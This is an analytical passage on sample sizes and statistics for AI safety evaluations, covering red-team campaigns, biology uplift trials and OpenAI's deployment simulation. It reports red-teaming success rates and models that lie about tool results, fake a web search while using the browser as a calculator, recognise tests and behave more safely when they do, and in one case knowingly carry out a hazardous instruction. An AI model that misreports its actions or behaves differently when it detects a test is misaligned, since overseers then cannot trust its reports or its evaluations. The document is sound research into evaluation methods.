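Some red teams continue after the first failure because the developer wants a list of weaknesses to fix. How long they should continue depends on how many distinct failures remain. Ecologists have methods for a similar problem, estimating how many species they haven't yet seen. If many of the failures found so far have turned up only once, there are probably more to find. The statistician I. J. Good published the basic idea in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing.

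Suppose 20 campaigns report 30 findings, covering 18 distinct failures. Twelve of these failures appeared in one campaign each, four in two campaigns, and two in five campaigns. Good and Turing's estimate of the chance that the next finding will be new is 12/30, or 40%. A later estimator by Anne Chao gives a rough minimum of (19/20) × 12²/(2 × 4), or about 17, for the number of failures still unseen. The team has therefore probably found no more than about half of the failures.

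Both estimates depend on someone deciding which findings are the same failure. They also cover only the failures that campaigns of the same kind could find. If every operator is told to look for one type of harm, repeated findings may make the list of failures look nearly complete when nobody has looked for other types.

### How instructions change the result

Feffer and colleagues tested the effect of instructions directly. They rewrote five sets of instructions given to human red-teamers in real exercises into 45 versions that varied in which types of harm they named and how specifically. An AI attacker followed each version to attack five open-weight AI models, producing 20,812 usable results.

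Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they didn't. Definitions of harm had the opposite effect, lowering the success rate from 18.7% to 15.1%. Attacks succeeded less often with medium-length instructions (14.9%) than with short ones (18.0%) or long ones (19.2%). The main patterns also appeared when a frontier model replaced the attacker or the target.

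The results for examples and definitions are weaker than one would expect from 20,812 attacks. Whether a version included them depended only on which of the five original sets it came from, so each comparison effectively has a sample of five. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge that other differences between the original sets could explain the results. They did vary how specifically the instructions named the harm, and the results differed little, at 18.3% for the broadest wording, 16.1% for the intermediate one and 17.3% for the most specific.

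The type of harm mattered nearly as much as the choice of target model. In the study's statistical model, a typical change in the type of harm multiplied or divided the odds of success by 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target. Two red teams could therefore report quite different success rates against the same target only because they were assigned different types of harm.

This adds to Kaur's definition of an independent repetition, because new operators who follow the same instructions may share the same blind spots. The developer should either vary the instructions between teams or limit its conclusion to exercises that use those instructions. A simulation can represent the shared blind spots by shifting the success rate of every campaign that uses the same instructions by the same amount. The size of that shift is unknown for human teams, because the experiment used only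 AI attackers. People also differ in knowledge and persistence, so total variation is probably larger between human teams than between AI attackers.

### The largest biology trial

Human uplift trials measure how much AI helps people with a task. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without AI and compare the results. These trials are the closest of all AI safety evaluations to a clinical trial, and the usual sample size formulae apply with little change.

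*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory example. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience used harmless materials to attempt tasks that model building a virus from its genetic sequence. All had internet access, and 77 could also use leading AI models of the time with the safety classifiers switched off. The primary endpoint was success at all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus.

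The researchers used simulation to choose the sample size. They assumed a success rate for each of the three tasks in each arm and a correlation of 0.4 between growing cells and producing virus. These assumptions gave overall success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, so the trial needed about 75 people per arm for 90% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level. If the tasks had been independent, the same per-task rates would have given overall rates of 13.0% and 31.2%, and the trial would have needed about 88 people per arm.

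In the trial, five of the 76 people in the internet-only arm (6.6%) and four of the 77 in the AI arm (5.2%) completed all three tasks. Hong and colleagues say the trial was underpowered because so few people succeeded. They calculate that it had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling. An exact calculation for their one-sided Fisher's exact test gives lower figures of 24% and 59%. With five successes in the internet-only arm, the AI arm would have needed at least 13 for a significant result. The trial could reliably have detected only a very large effect, such as a fourfold increase in the success rate, for which the power was about 95%.

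Other reasonable guesses would have led to very different sample sizes. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people, including superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), to predict the trial's results before they were known. The table shows the sample sizes implied by their median predictions at the trial's significance level and power.

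| Source of the assumed success rates | Without AI | With AI | Participants needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trial's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 75 |
| All forecasters | 12% | 27% | 118 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 281 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 388 |

AI may have helped even though the trial found no significant difference. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the trial can't exclude a doubling. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends 95% power when the error would be missing a danger. Excluding a doubling with that power would take about 640 people per arm at the trial's one-sided 5% level, assuming a true success rate of 6.6% in both arms. In total, that is more than eight times as many people as the trial had.

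### Getting more from each participant

Hong and colleagues also measured partial progress, which gives more information when few people finish. The AI arm had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. After the trial, the researchers fitted a statistical model to all five tasks (the core three plus pipetting and measuring RNA) and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. A red team could use the same kind of analysis for time to first failure.

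The evidence that AI helped people grow cells is suggestive. In the full sample, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the p-value was 0.025. But that is still above 0.0125, the first threshold in Holm's correction for four tasks, and excluding people based on attendance loses some of the protection of randomisation. Hong and colleagues chose not to correct for multiple tests because each task measures a different skill.

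Intermediate endpoints can also contain labelling errors. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, published in November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues re-examined the participants' notebooks and AI conversations. The original data recorded 56 people in the AI arm as having requested the right DNA pieces. Many had also requested wrong ones, and only 29 went on to use both the right pieces and the right method. Since 12 people succeeded at this task, the success rate at the hands-on stage could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), rather than 21% (12 of 56). This changes the explanation for the primary endpoint, though not the endpoint itself, because bad advice from the AI may have stopped many people before their laboratory skills mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, so a new trial might find a larger effect.

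### Smaller trials and larger effects

Other biology trials have been much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a 2024 RAND study with 15 red-team cells, an OpenAI trial with 50 experts and 50 students, and an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people. None found a significant effect. RAND counted cells, or small teams, because people who work together don't provide independent results. A red team should count campaigns for the same reason.

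*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees tried to make bacteria produce a protein. Three of the five people with AI succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If those were the true success rates, a trial of this size would produce a significant result in a one-sided test only 14% of the time.

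Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies shouldn't rely on statistical power at all, because people vary too much and the outcomes are hard to measure. They instead recommend detailed records of how people use AI. That makes sense for a pilot, but randomisation and larger samples are meant to deal with variation between people. Their advice to split the task into segments that everyone attempts, even after failing an earlier one, seems more useful because it would give researchers data on every stage from every participant.

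A small trial can be enough when the effect is very large. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices computer-based biology problems and found that those using AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). Ten participants worked on six of the eight problem sets, alternating between having AI and not having it. This reduces the effect of differences in ability on the comparison, but ten people are still a small sample of novices, however many questions they answer. The laboratory trial would probably have detected an effect this large, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the contrast between the two studies. The contrast could reflect the difference between answering questions and doing laboratory work.

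### Standards, contamination and cost

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a significance level of 0.005 for new claims about the effects of AI, because early false positives could set bad precedents. For the success rates that Hong and colleagues assumed, a two-sided test at that level would need about 147 people per arm instead of 75. The stricter level makes sense for claims that AI helps people learn or work, but in a safety trial it makes a real danger easier to miss unless the sample is larger. The paper also recommends planning enough power for subgroups. If a trial has two equal subgroups, detecting a difference between their effects takes four times as many people as detecting an overall effect of the same size.

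Control participants may also use AI in secret. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, warns that they can do this at home after a session. If a tenth of the control group gets the full benefit of AI, the measured effect shrinks by a tenth, and the trial needs about 23% more people. Hong and colleagues blocked AI tools on the study's devices, and only four of the 76 people in the internet arm reported using any.

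METR (2026), an evaluation group whose researcher helped run the trial, reports that it cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to set up. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. METR therefore proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether benchmarks predict what people can do with AI, and using the benchmarks to test each new model in between. Most of the cost is fixed, so a trial could include several models at once, but each additional arm would need enough participants of its own.

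## Where the assumed failure rates come from

The laboratory trial of AI help for novices had little power because the assumed success rates in the simulation used to size it were much too high. A simulation can only find the right sample size for the rates people put into it. AI evaluators have the same problem, and the failure rates they need are usually much lower and harder to guess.

### What a wrong guess costs

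An evaluator who wants a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure needs about 3/*p* prompts, where *p* is the failure rate (the zero-failure rule). A rate of 1% requires 299 prompts and a rate of 0.2% requires 1,497, so an evaluator who assumes 1% when the true rate is 0.2% will run only about a fifth of the prompts needed.

Comparisons between models also need more prompts when the failure rate is lower. Testing 3,679 prompts per model gives 80% power to detect a halving of the failure rate from 1%, but only 30% power to detect a halving from 0.2%.

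In certification, the developer chooses the threshold, so a wrong guess about the model's failure rate doesn't make a false pass more likely. It affects only the test's power, and guessing too low is much worse than guessing too high. A guess that is too high makes the test larger than necessary, but if the guess is too low, a model can have a failure rate well below the threshold and still usually fail the test, as a model with a 0.5% failure rate does under the 628-prompt plan.

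### How often medical trials guess wrong

Lee and colleagues suggest basing a simulation's assumptions on historical data or a meta-analysis. In *Accuracy of Event Rate and Effect Size Estimation in Major Cardiovascular Trials*, Olivier, Struß and colleagues (2024) checked how accurate such assumptions were in 344 cardiovascular trials from three leading journals. About half of the trials with usable data took the expected event rate in the control group from one or more earlier randomised trials. More than a quarter gave no source. 57% gave no justification for the expected treatment effect.

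The event rate was lower than planned in 61% of trials, with a median of 9% against an expected 11%. The treatment effect was smaller than planned in 82% of trials. Researchers typically expected the treatment to multiply the risk by 0.72, but the observed figure was 0.91.

The second error increases the required sample size far more. If 0.72 and 0.91 are treated as ratios of event rates, a trial designed for an event rate of 11% and a ratio of 0.72 needs about 1,410 patients per arm for 80% power. If the event rate is 9%, it needs about 1,760. If the ratio is also 0.91, it needs about 18,800.

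Olivier and colleagues think some overestimation of effects is unavoidable, because a trial is ethical only when doctors are unsure whether the treatment works, and many treatments turn out not to work. They also suggest that event rates fall as medical care improves, which makes older data misleading. AI developers should expect a similar problem when they take a failure rate from an older model.

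Other fields are no better at predicting the numbers they use to size their studies. *A systematic review of sample size estimation accuracy on power* found that 51 of 70 malaria trials overestimated the effect by more than 10%, and that the predicted and observed effects were barely correlated. In *Evaluation of a Web-Based Medication Reconciliation Application Within a Primary Care Setting*, researchers planned a trial assuming that about 50% of patients' medication lists would be completely accurate. When they checked partway through, the figure was 4%.

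Tavernier and Giraudeau (2015), in *Sample Size Calculation*, estimated how such errors affect power even when researchers guess the treatment effect correctly. They drew 10,000 random errors in the other assumptions, based on those found in 147 published trials, and applied them to trials planned for 80% power. Real power was below 60% in 23% of trials that measured a continuous outcome such as cholesterol, 18% of those that measured the time to an event, and none of those with a yes-or-no outcome.

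That last result is less reassuring for AI because Tavernier and Giraudeau held the difference between the two success rates fixed, so a wrong guess about the control group changed only the amount of noise. If an AI developer wants to detect a halving of the failure rate, a lower starting rate also makes the difference smaller. If the true rates are 0.7% and 0.35% instead of 1% and 0.5%, power falls from the planned 80% to 67%.

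### Pilots, older models and real conversations

A pilot run on the new model is the most direct source for an assumed failure rate, but a small pilot gives little information about rare failures. For example, one failure in 500 prompts gives a 95% interval from 0.005% to 1.1%, a range of more than 200-fold.

More data exist for earlier models, but their failure rates may not carry over to a new one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports how often four successive GPT-5 models produced disallowed content in ChatGPT. Extremist content appeared in 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and then 4.6 of every 100,000 replies. Across nine content categories and three changes of model, the rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 of 27 cases.

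Real conversations are another source, either from the developer's own product or from public collections. Their rates are a share of all replies, while a misuse rate is a share of replies to harmful requests, which most users don't make. GPT-5.4 helped with violent wrongdoing in 15.9 of every 100,000 replies. If one message in 100 were a request for such help, the misuse rate would be 1.6%, and if one in 1,000 were, it would be 16%. A developer who wants to use traffic data to plan a test of ransomware requests also needs to know how common those requests are.

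The developer can resample the results of an earlier test, much as Haviari did with the stroke patients, instead of estimating a rate. The program draws whole prompts or families of paraphrases at random, with replacement, and keeps all the graded answers for each one, so the developer doesn't have to assume a beta distribution.

Resampling doesn't work when the pilot contains no failures. Every artificial test then has no failures either, so the estimated power is 100% at any sample size. False passes can't be estimated, because that requires drawing the failing prompts more often until the average failure rate reaches 1%, and there are no failing prompts to draw. A single failure makes this possible, but every artificial failure is then a copy of that one.

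A parametric model avoids an estimate of zero, but often only by adding a small constant. Jeffreys smoothing, a common method, adds half a failure to the failure count and one prompt to the total. A pilot with no failures then gives an estimated rate of 0.98% if it has 50 prompts and 0.20% if it has 250. These rates happen to match the running example's threshold and its assumed safe rate, but they differ only because the pilots are different sizes.

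One of Williams and colleagues' comparison methods used three earlier models' results on OpenAI's standard test of difficult prompts to predict how often GPT-5.4 would produce extremist content. None of those models had produced any on the test. After smoothing, the method predicted a rate of 0.1 per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 46 times as high.

### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The main method that Williams and colleagues tested predicts failure rates by replaying real conversations. They take a random sample of user messages from a recent model's traffic, along with the conversation before each one. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and AI graders label it. The share of replies that show a given behaviour is the forecast for the new model. After release, the same graders label a sample of its real replies to check the forecast.

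The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after software had removed identifying details. Of the 20 categories it covered, 11 were kinds of disallowed content and the other 9 were mostly kinds of dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results.

The researchers registered three hypotheses before GPT-5.4 was released. The first was that the simulation would predict GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming they would match the previous model's. The second was that it would predict them better than forecasts based on the difficult prompts, which were available for nine categories. The third was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in at least 0.003% of traffic.

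After the release, but before looking at the results, the team improved the simulation and filed new forecasts. They later found and corrected two errors in the comparison figures. The table gives the p-values for the first two hypotheses at each stage.

| Forecasts | Better than the previous model's rates? | Better than the difficult prompts? |
|---|---|---|
| Filed before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
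| Revised before anyone saw the results | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The first hypothesis therefore failed. The second has some support, but Williams and colleagues don't consider it confirmed, because they made the corrections after seeing the results. Their original forecasts, made before release, supported neither. The third hypothesis held up, since an automated audit of GPT-5.4's conversations found no new kind of misalignment.

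The first result is weaker evidence against the simulation than it appears. The scoring rule gives most weight to common behaviours, and one category, fabricated facts, was enough to make the simulation's total score worse. The simulation came closer to the new rate than the previous model's rate did in 8 of the 11 cases where a category's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 where it changed less. However, a developer doesn't know in advance which rates will change that much.

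OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares forecast rates with real rates for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate, and the median error was a factor of 1.5. The table shows six of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, as rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | Previous model | Forecast | GPT-5.4 after release |
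|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. It predicted a large fall from the previous model's rate, but the rate more than tripled. The forecasts were also too low in eight of the eleven categories of disallowed content. A developer who plans a certification test from forecasts like these would tend to make it too small.

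### Where the errors came from

A forecast could be wrong because the conversations are older or because the simulated environment differs from the real one. To separate the two, the researchers also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own deployment in the simulated environment. Apart from chance, any difference between its failure rates in this test and in real use must come from the environment, such as tools that behave differently from those in the product. The difference between its simulated rates on these messages and on messages from the previous model's users shows the effect of using older conversations.

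The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated replies through different software from the live product's, a mismatch they have since fixed. A developer can run the same check before a launch by simulating the currently deployed model and comparing the result with that model's real traffic. If the two differ greatly, the forecast for the new model deserves little trust.

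Older conversations were a smaller problem, but they still mattered. Misbehaviour rates often varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models, although changes to the product's instructions may explain some of this. The researchers therefore suspect they should have used only the most recent traffic.

Agents that use many tools are harder to simulate, because the right reply from a tool depends on files and websites that keep changing. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. In a separate experiment with 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, another AI model imitated the tools. When the imitating model had a copy of the code and records of past tool calls, among other aids, a second model mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

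Outside evaluators can't normally see a company's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent OpenAI traffic. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough for a first guess at a sample size, and probably better than a small pilot. Replayed conversations also look less like tests, which matters if models behave differently when they detect a test.

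OpenAI has adopted deployment simulation. Its GPT-5.5 system card includes estimates of disallowed content on production-like traffic, and its *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) lists the method among the company's current measurements.

### How rare a behaviour the audit could find

By the zero-failure rule, about 100,000 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a behaviour that occurs in 0.003% of conversations. Williams and colleagues used about 700,000 for the same threshold because they set a stricter requirement.

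They assumed that the audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new behaviours and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5% for each. A behaviour has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times if its expected count is 20.0. Dividing 20 by 700,000 gives 0.00286%, so their derivation is correct. The zero-failure rule requires an expected count of only 3.0. Most of the increase comes from requiring ten cases instead of one. That requirement alone would take about 550,000 conversations.

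The threshold depends on the strong assumption that the audit notices every behaviour that appears ten times among 700,000 conversations. The main evidence is that the audit, applied afterwards to a simulation of GPT-5.1, would have found calculator hacking before that model's release, but this behaviour was relatively common in the model. If the audit noticed only half of all cases and still needed to notice ten, the threshold would double. The calculation also treats conversations as independent, which is doubtful if a few users produce most of the cases.

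OpenAI gives a separate limit for measuring behaviours, and doesn't expect the method to work for any that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. Much rarer failures could still matter. A sample of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to cause problems and correcting for it afterwards, but they haven't tested this.

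### Averaging over the guesses

If a forecast could easily be wrong by a factor of two, the developer should calculate power at more than one rate. Assurance is power averaged over the plausible values of the unknown quantities, weighted by how likely each value is. Suppose the developer thinks the model's true failure rate is equally likely to be 0.1%, 0.2% or 0.4%. The 628-prompt plan passes models with these failure rates 97%, 87% and 54% of the time, so its assurance is 79%, and the 87% power at the middle rate was too optimistic. For an assurance of at least 80%, the developer needs the 773-prompt plan, which allows three failures and has an assurance of 85%.

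Assurance has a ceiling if the model might be unsafe. If the assumed failure rate could be wrong by a factor of five either way, the three rates are 0.04%, 0.2% and 1%. The assurance of the 628-prompt plan is then 64%. A larger test with the same limit on false passes could not raise it above 68%, because a model at the threshold should fail. A developer who finds such a ceiling should consider making the model safer before paying for a larger test.

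*Hybrid sample size calculations for cluster randomised trials using assurance* (Williamson, Tishkovskaya and Wilson, 2025) avoids the ceiling by fixing the effect at the smallest one that matters and averaging only over the other unknowns. Its example is a trial of treatment for incontinence after a stroke, in which whole hospital units are assigned to a treatment. An earlier feasibility trial was too small to estimate precisely the correlation between patients in the same unit, so the planners combined estimates from 16 earlier trials, weighted by experts' views of their relevance. The middle estimate was 0.03, but the 95% interval ran from 0.001 to 0.33.

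With 40 units, the trial needs 480 patients if it is planned around the middle estimate of the correlation, 680 if the calculation averages over the whole range, and 2,280 if it assumes a cautiously high correlation. An AI developer could do the same with the correlation between paraphrases. *Bayesian design and analysis of two-arm cluster randomised trials using assurance* extends assurance to yes-or-no outcomes, the kind most misuse tests record.

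Averaging over the credible correlations requires a much smaller evaluation than planning for the largest one, but it is suitable only for power. The average false-pass rate could be low even if unsafe models pass often at one of those correlations.

### Changing the sample size midway

The developer can also start with a guess at the failure rate and revise the sample size partway through the test. Medical researchers call the first part of such a study an internal pilot, because its results also count in the final analysis. Tavernier and Giraudeau point out that patients in an internal pilot should represent the trial better than patients in an earlier study.

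Whether this requires a statistical correction depends on what the researchers look at. The FDA's draft guideline recommends using blinded data, which don't show who received which treatment, to adjust the sample size for a nuisance parameter. Researchers comparing two AI models could similarly count both models' failures together. Suppose they expected failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, which would give about 15 failures in total in the first 1,000 prompts per model, but they find only six. If the new model's rate is still half the old one's, the two rates are about 0.4% and 0.2%, and the comparison needs 9,243 prompts per model instead of 3,679.

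The draft accepts the usual analysis after some blinded adjustments, such as in a reasonably large trial testing whether one treatment is better on a continuous outcome. It warns that the same analysis can produce too many false positives in a trial meant to show that a treatment isn't much worse. A developer who wants to show that a new model is no less safe than the old one should therefore simulate the whole procedure, including the adjustment.

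Changing the sample size in response to the estimated treatment effect is riskier. The FDA says it can more than double the type I error rate if the analysis ignores the change. A developer running a certification test can't stay blinded, because the failure rate is the result. Suppose the test allows two failures in 628 prompts and the developer finds three. If the developer then extends the test to 773 prompts, where the binomial rule allows three failures, the chance of a false pass rises from 5.0% to 6.8%.

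The developer can safely change the plan partway through if the change doesn't raise the remaining chance of a false pass. Suppose the first 299 prompts produce one failure. Under the 628-prompt plan, a model with a 1% failure rate would still pass if it failed at most once in the remaining 329 prompts, which has a 15.8% chance. The developer may replace those 329 prompts with any new test that such a model has at most a 15.8% chance of passing. For example, a test of 463 prompts that allows up to two failures would raise the chance that a model with a 0.2% failure rate passes from that point from 86% to 93%. The overall limit on false passes still holds, provided the prompts are independent and the developer makes the change before seeing any more results.

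The FDA also wants researchers to set minimum and maximum sample sizes beforehand. A maximum is especially useful when failures are rare, because the interim estimate is so uncertain. Six failures in 2,000 answers are compatible with an average failure rate from 0.11% to 0.65%, so the revised sample size of 9,243 could be wrong by a factor of two or more.

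## Where the comparison with patient trials fails

Even if the developer guesses the failure rate accurately, its simulation uses assumptions from medicine that don't hold for AI models. Patients come from a population that existed before the trial, and none of them is trying to make the drug fail. A developer writes its own test prompts, sends them to a single model that may detect that it is being tested, and then releases the model to people who will look for its weaknesses. The developer can represent some of these differences by adding a parameter to the simulation, but it has no data to set one for the others.

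### Prompts that somebody wrote

Trial patients are real members of the population that doctors want to treat, even if they are an unusual part of it, but many misuse prompts never came from a user. Kaur points out that a run without failures therefore bounds the average failure rate over the distribution of test prompts, *Q*, but not over the distribution of requests after release, *P*. All the failures could lie among requests that are very rare in *Q* and very common in *P*. The developer needs a further assumption to link the two distributions.

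Kaur also measured how much benchmark prompts differ from real queries, comparing AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. One similarity score was based on shared words and the other on a neural network's representation of meaning. On the first score, the benchmark prompts had a similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. On the second, the figures were 0.19 and 0.055.

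The developer can't learn much from these figures. Most chatbot users aren't asking for malware, so a set of misuse requests should look different from ordinary traffic. Kaur acknowledges that the benchmarks could be far from ordinary use and still close to real attacks. Checking this would take a large public collection of real attacks. Kaur believes none exists and considers building one more urgent than making benchmarks bigger.

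A simulation can account for a mismatch between the test and real misuse if the developer can put a limit on it. If no kind of request is more than three times as common in real misuse as in the test, the real failure rate is at most three times the rate on the test distribution. To show that the real rate is below 1%, the developer then has to show that the test rate is below a third of 1%, which takes 898 clean prompts instead of 299. But no such limit exists for requests that the test leaves out. If these make up 5% of real misuse, a model that fails on all of them and on 1% of the rest has a failure rate of almost 6%, and adding more prompts from the same pool would not reveal the extra failures.

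Trials have a similar weakness, since they often exclude very old patients and people with several diseases. Randomisation still protects the comparison between the arms, because chance alone decides who gets the new drug. When a developer compares two models, sending both the same prompts protects the comparison even better. Certification has no second arm and relies on random sampling from a stated pool, which supports claims only about that pool.

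Even a comparison between models can mislead if the developer picked the prompts because an older model failed on them. Suppose two models each fail 1% of the time. Failures on the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5 between two answers from the same model and 0.3 between answers from different models. On prompts where the old model has failed once, it fails again 50.5% of the time, while the new model fails 30.7% of the time. The new model looks much safer, although the two are equally safe. A drug trial would have the same problem if it recruited only patients whom the old drug had failed.

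OpenAI chooses its standard difficult prompts in this way. Williams and colleagues tested whether scores on these prompts predicted if real failure rates would rise or fall from one model to the next. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction correctly 54% of the time, about the same as chance, while replayed traffic did so 92% of the time. These percentages are rough because there were only 13 such changes, but the difficult prompts were clearly a poor guide.

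A developer can also train a model, deliberately or not, to refuse the exact requests in a public benchmark. Kaur distinguishes refusing particular wordings from reliably avoiding the harm, and wants evaluators to report how consistently a model responds when requests are reworded and how it responds to new kinds of attack. Test sets that independent bodies keep under controlled access would also help.

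### One subject that keeps changing

A trial with 628 patients supports a claim about future patients because it tested 628 different people. A test that gives 628 prompts to one model has only one subject, so it supports a claim about how that model would answer new prompts, but not about other models. A developer who compared one model from each training method to show that a method makes models safer would be running the equivalent of a trial with one patient per arm.

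Certification needs only one subject because the developer wants to release only this model. A fresh conversation also retains nothing from the last prompt, so the developer can test two configurations on the same prompts without the carry-over effects that complicate trials in which patients switch drugs.

The comparison with patient trials is difficult because the system being tested keeps changing. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, which of two models is safer depends on the configuration. On single harmful requests without a system prompt, Fable 5.1 failed more often than Claude Opus 5 (5.33% against 3.66%). With the chat product's instructions, it failed less often (0.47% against 1.46%). Both tests left out the classifiers that screen conversations in production. When a classifier flags a conversation, the product can switch to a different model, so a user may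 deal with more than one model in a single conversation. Anthropic found that this switch made behaviour slightly worse on several measures.

A simulation can treat each update as a random change in the failure rate. If an update could at most double the rate, a developer who wants a 1% certificate to remain valid after it has to certify the current version at 0.5%, which takes 598 clean prompts. But the developer has to estimate the size of the change from past versions, and the failure rates of successive GPT-5 models often changed by more than a factor of 1.5.

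It is better to repeat the test after every change, since answers are cheap, but the analysis must then account for the repeats. If twelve updates in a year all had a failure rate of exactly 1%, and each was tested on 628 fresh prompts, the chance that at least one would pass is 46%.

### Models that recognise the test

Patients also know that they are in a trial and may behave differently because of it. In a blinded trial this affects both arms about equally, so most of the effect cancels out when the arms are compared, but a certification test has no second arm.

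Models are good at recognising tests when asked to. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to classify transcripts from a collection of 746 as tests or real use. It scored each model by AUROC, the chance that the model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The ranking can change depending on which models' real conversations are included, so the scores should be interpreted with care.

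Williams and colleagues at OpenAI found a sharper contrast when they had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts afterwards. It labelled as tests 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from each group of traditional evaluations, but only 5.38% of those from real conversations. It seemed to recognize most of the tests from obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked, up from 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Unprompted mentions of being tested fell from 11.0% to 2.3%, so a developer who counted only those mentions would have thought the problem was shrinking.

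*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the evidence mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) sampled 500 answers to each of 55 misuse prompts from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model. It refused 34.7% of the time when its reasoning didn't mention a test, 42.6% when it suspected a test of its abilities, and 79.8% when it suspected a test of its safety. However, they had chosen the prompts that aroused the most suspicion, and the gap is only a correlation, since a blatantly harmful request might cause both the suspicion and the refusal.

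*SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, found a smaller gap. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the episodes in which it suspected a test and in 39% of the others. But in one episode a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct response to a simulated test, then carried out the hazardous instruction anyway.

Anthropic has treated evaluation awareness as a bigger problem for some tests than for others. Its system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that evaluation awareness had so far affected behaviour only modestly. Earlier, the company decided not to publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three extreme scenarios because the model showed many signs of recognising them as tests, according to a passage quoted on a software developer's blog (Willison, 2025).

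To represent this, a simulation needs the share of test prompts that the model recognises and the factor by which recognition changes its failure rate. Suppose a model fails on 1% of real requests and recognises every test prompt. If recognition lowers its failure rate in the same proportion as DeepSeek's unsafe actions fell, from 39 to 24, it fails on 0.62% of test prompts and passes the 628-prompt test 26% of the time instead of 5%. If the rate falls in the same proportion as Qwen's share of answers without a refusal, from 65.3% to 20.2%, the model passes 69% of the time.

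A developer who knew the factor could compensate with a larger test. In the Qwen case, the developer would need 967 clean prompts instead of 299. But if a model recognises 95% of the prompts and never fails on those, the developer needs 5,990 clean prompts, and if it recognises all of them, no number of prompts is enough.

Comparisons between models can also be biased, because newer models tend to recognise more tests. Suppose the Qwen factor applies to two models with the same real failure rate, but the older model recognises half the prompts and the newer one recognises 90%. The newer model's failure rate on the test will be 42% lower than the older model's.

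The developer can estimate the factor with a randomised experiment, sending some requests in the usual test format and others in a realistic setting. Detecting a difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.31% takes about 1,700 independent prompts in each format. But the experiment measures only the effect of the cues that the tester thought to vary, and a model might recognise both formats as tests. Replaying real conversations removes more cues. In OpenAI's replays, all three measures of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their level in real traffic.

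Outside testing doesn't solve the problem. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that two Claude models didn't spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but said it couldn't rule out that they behaved differently because they knew they were being tested.

### Attackers who try again

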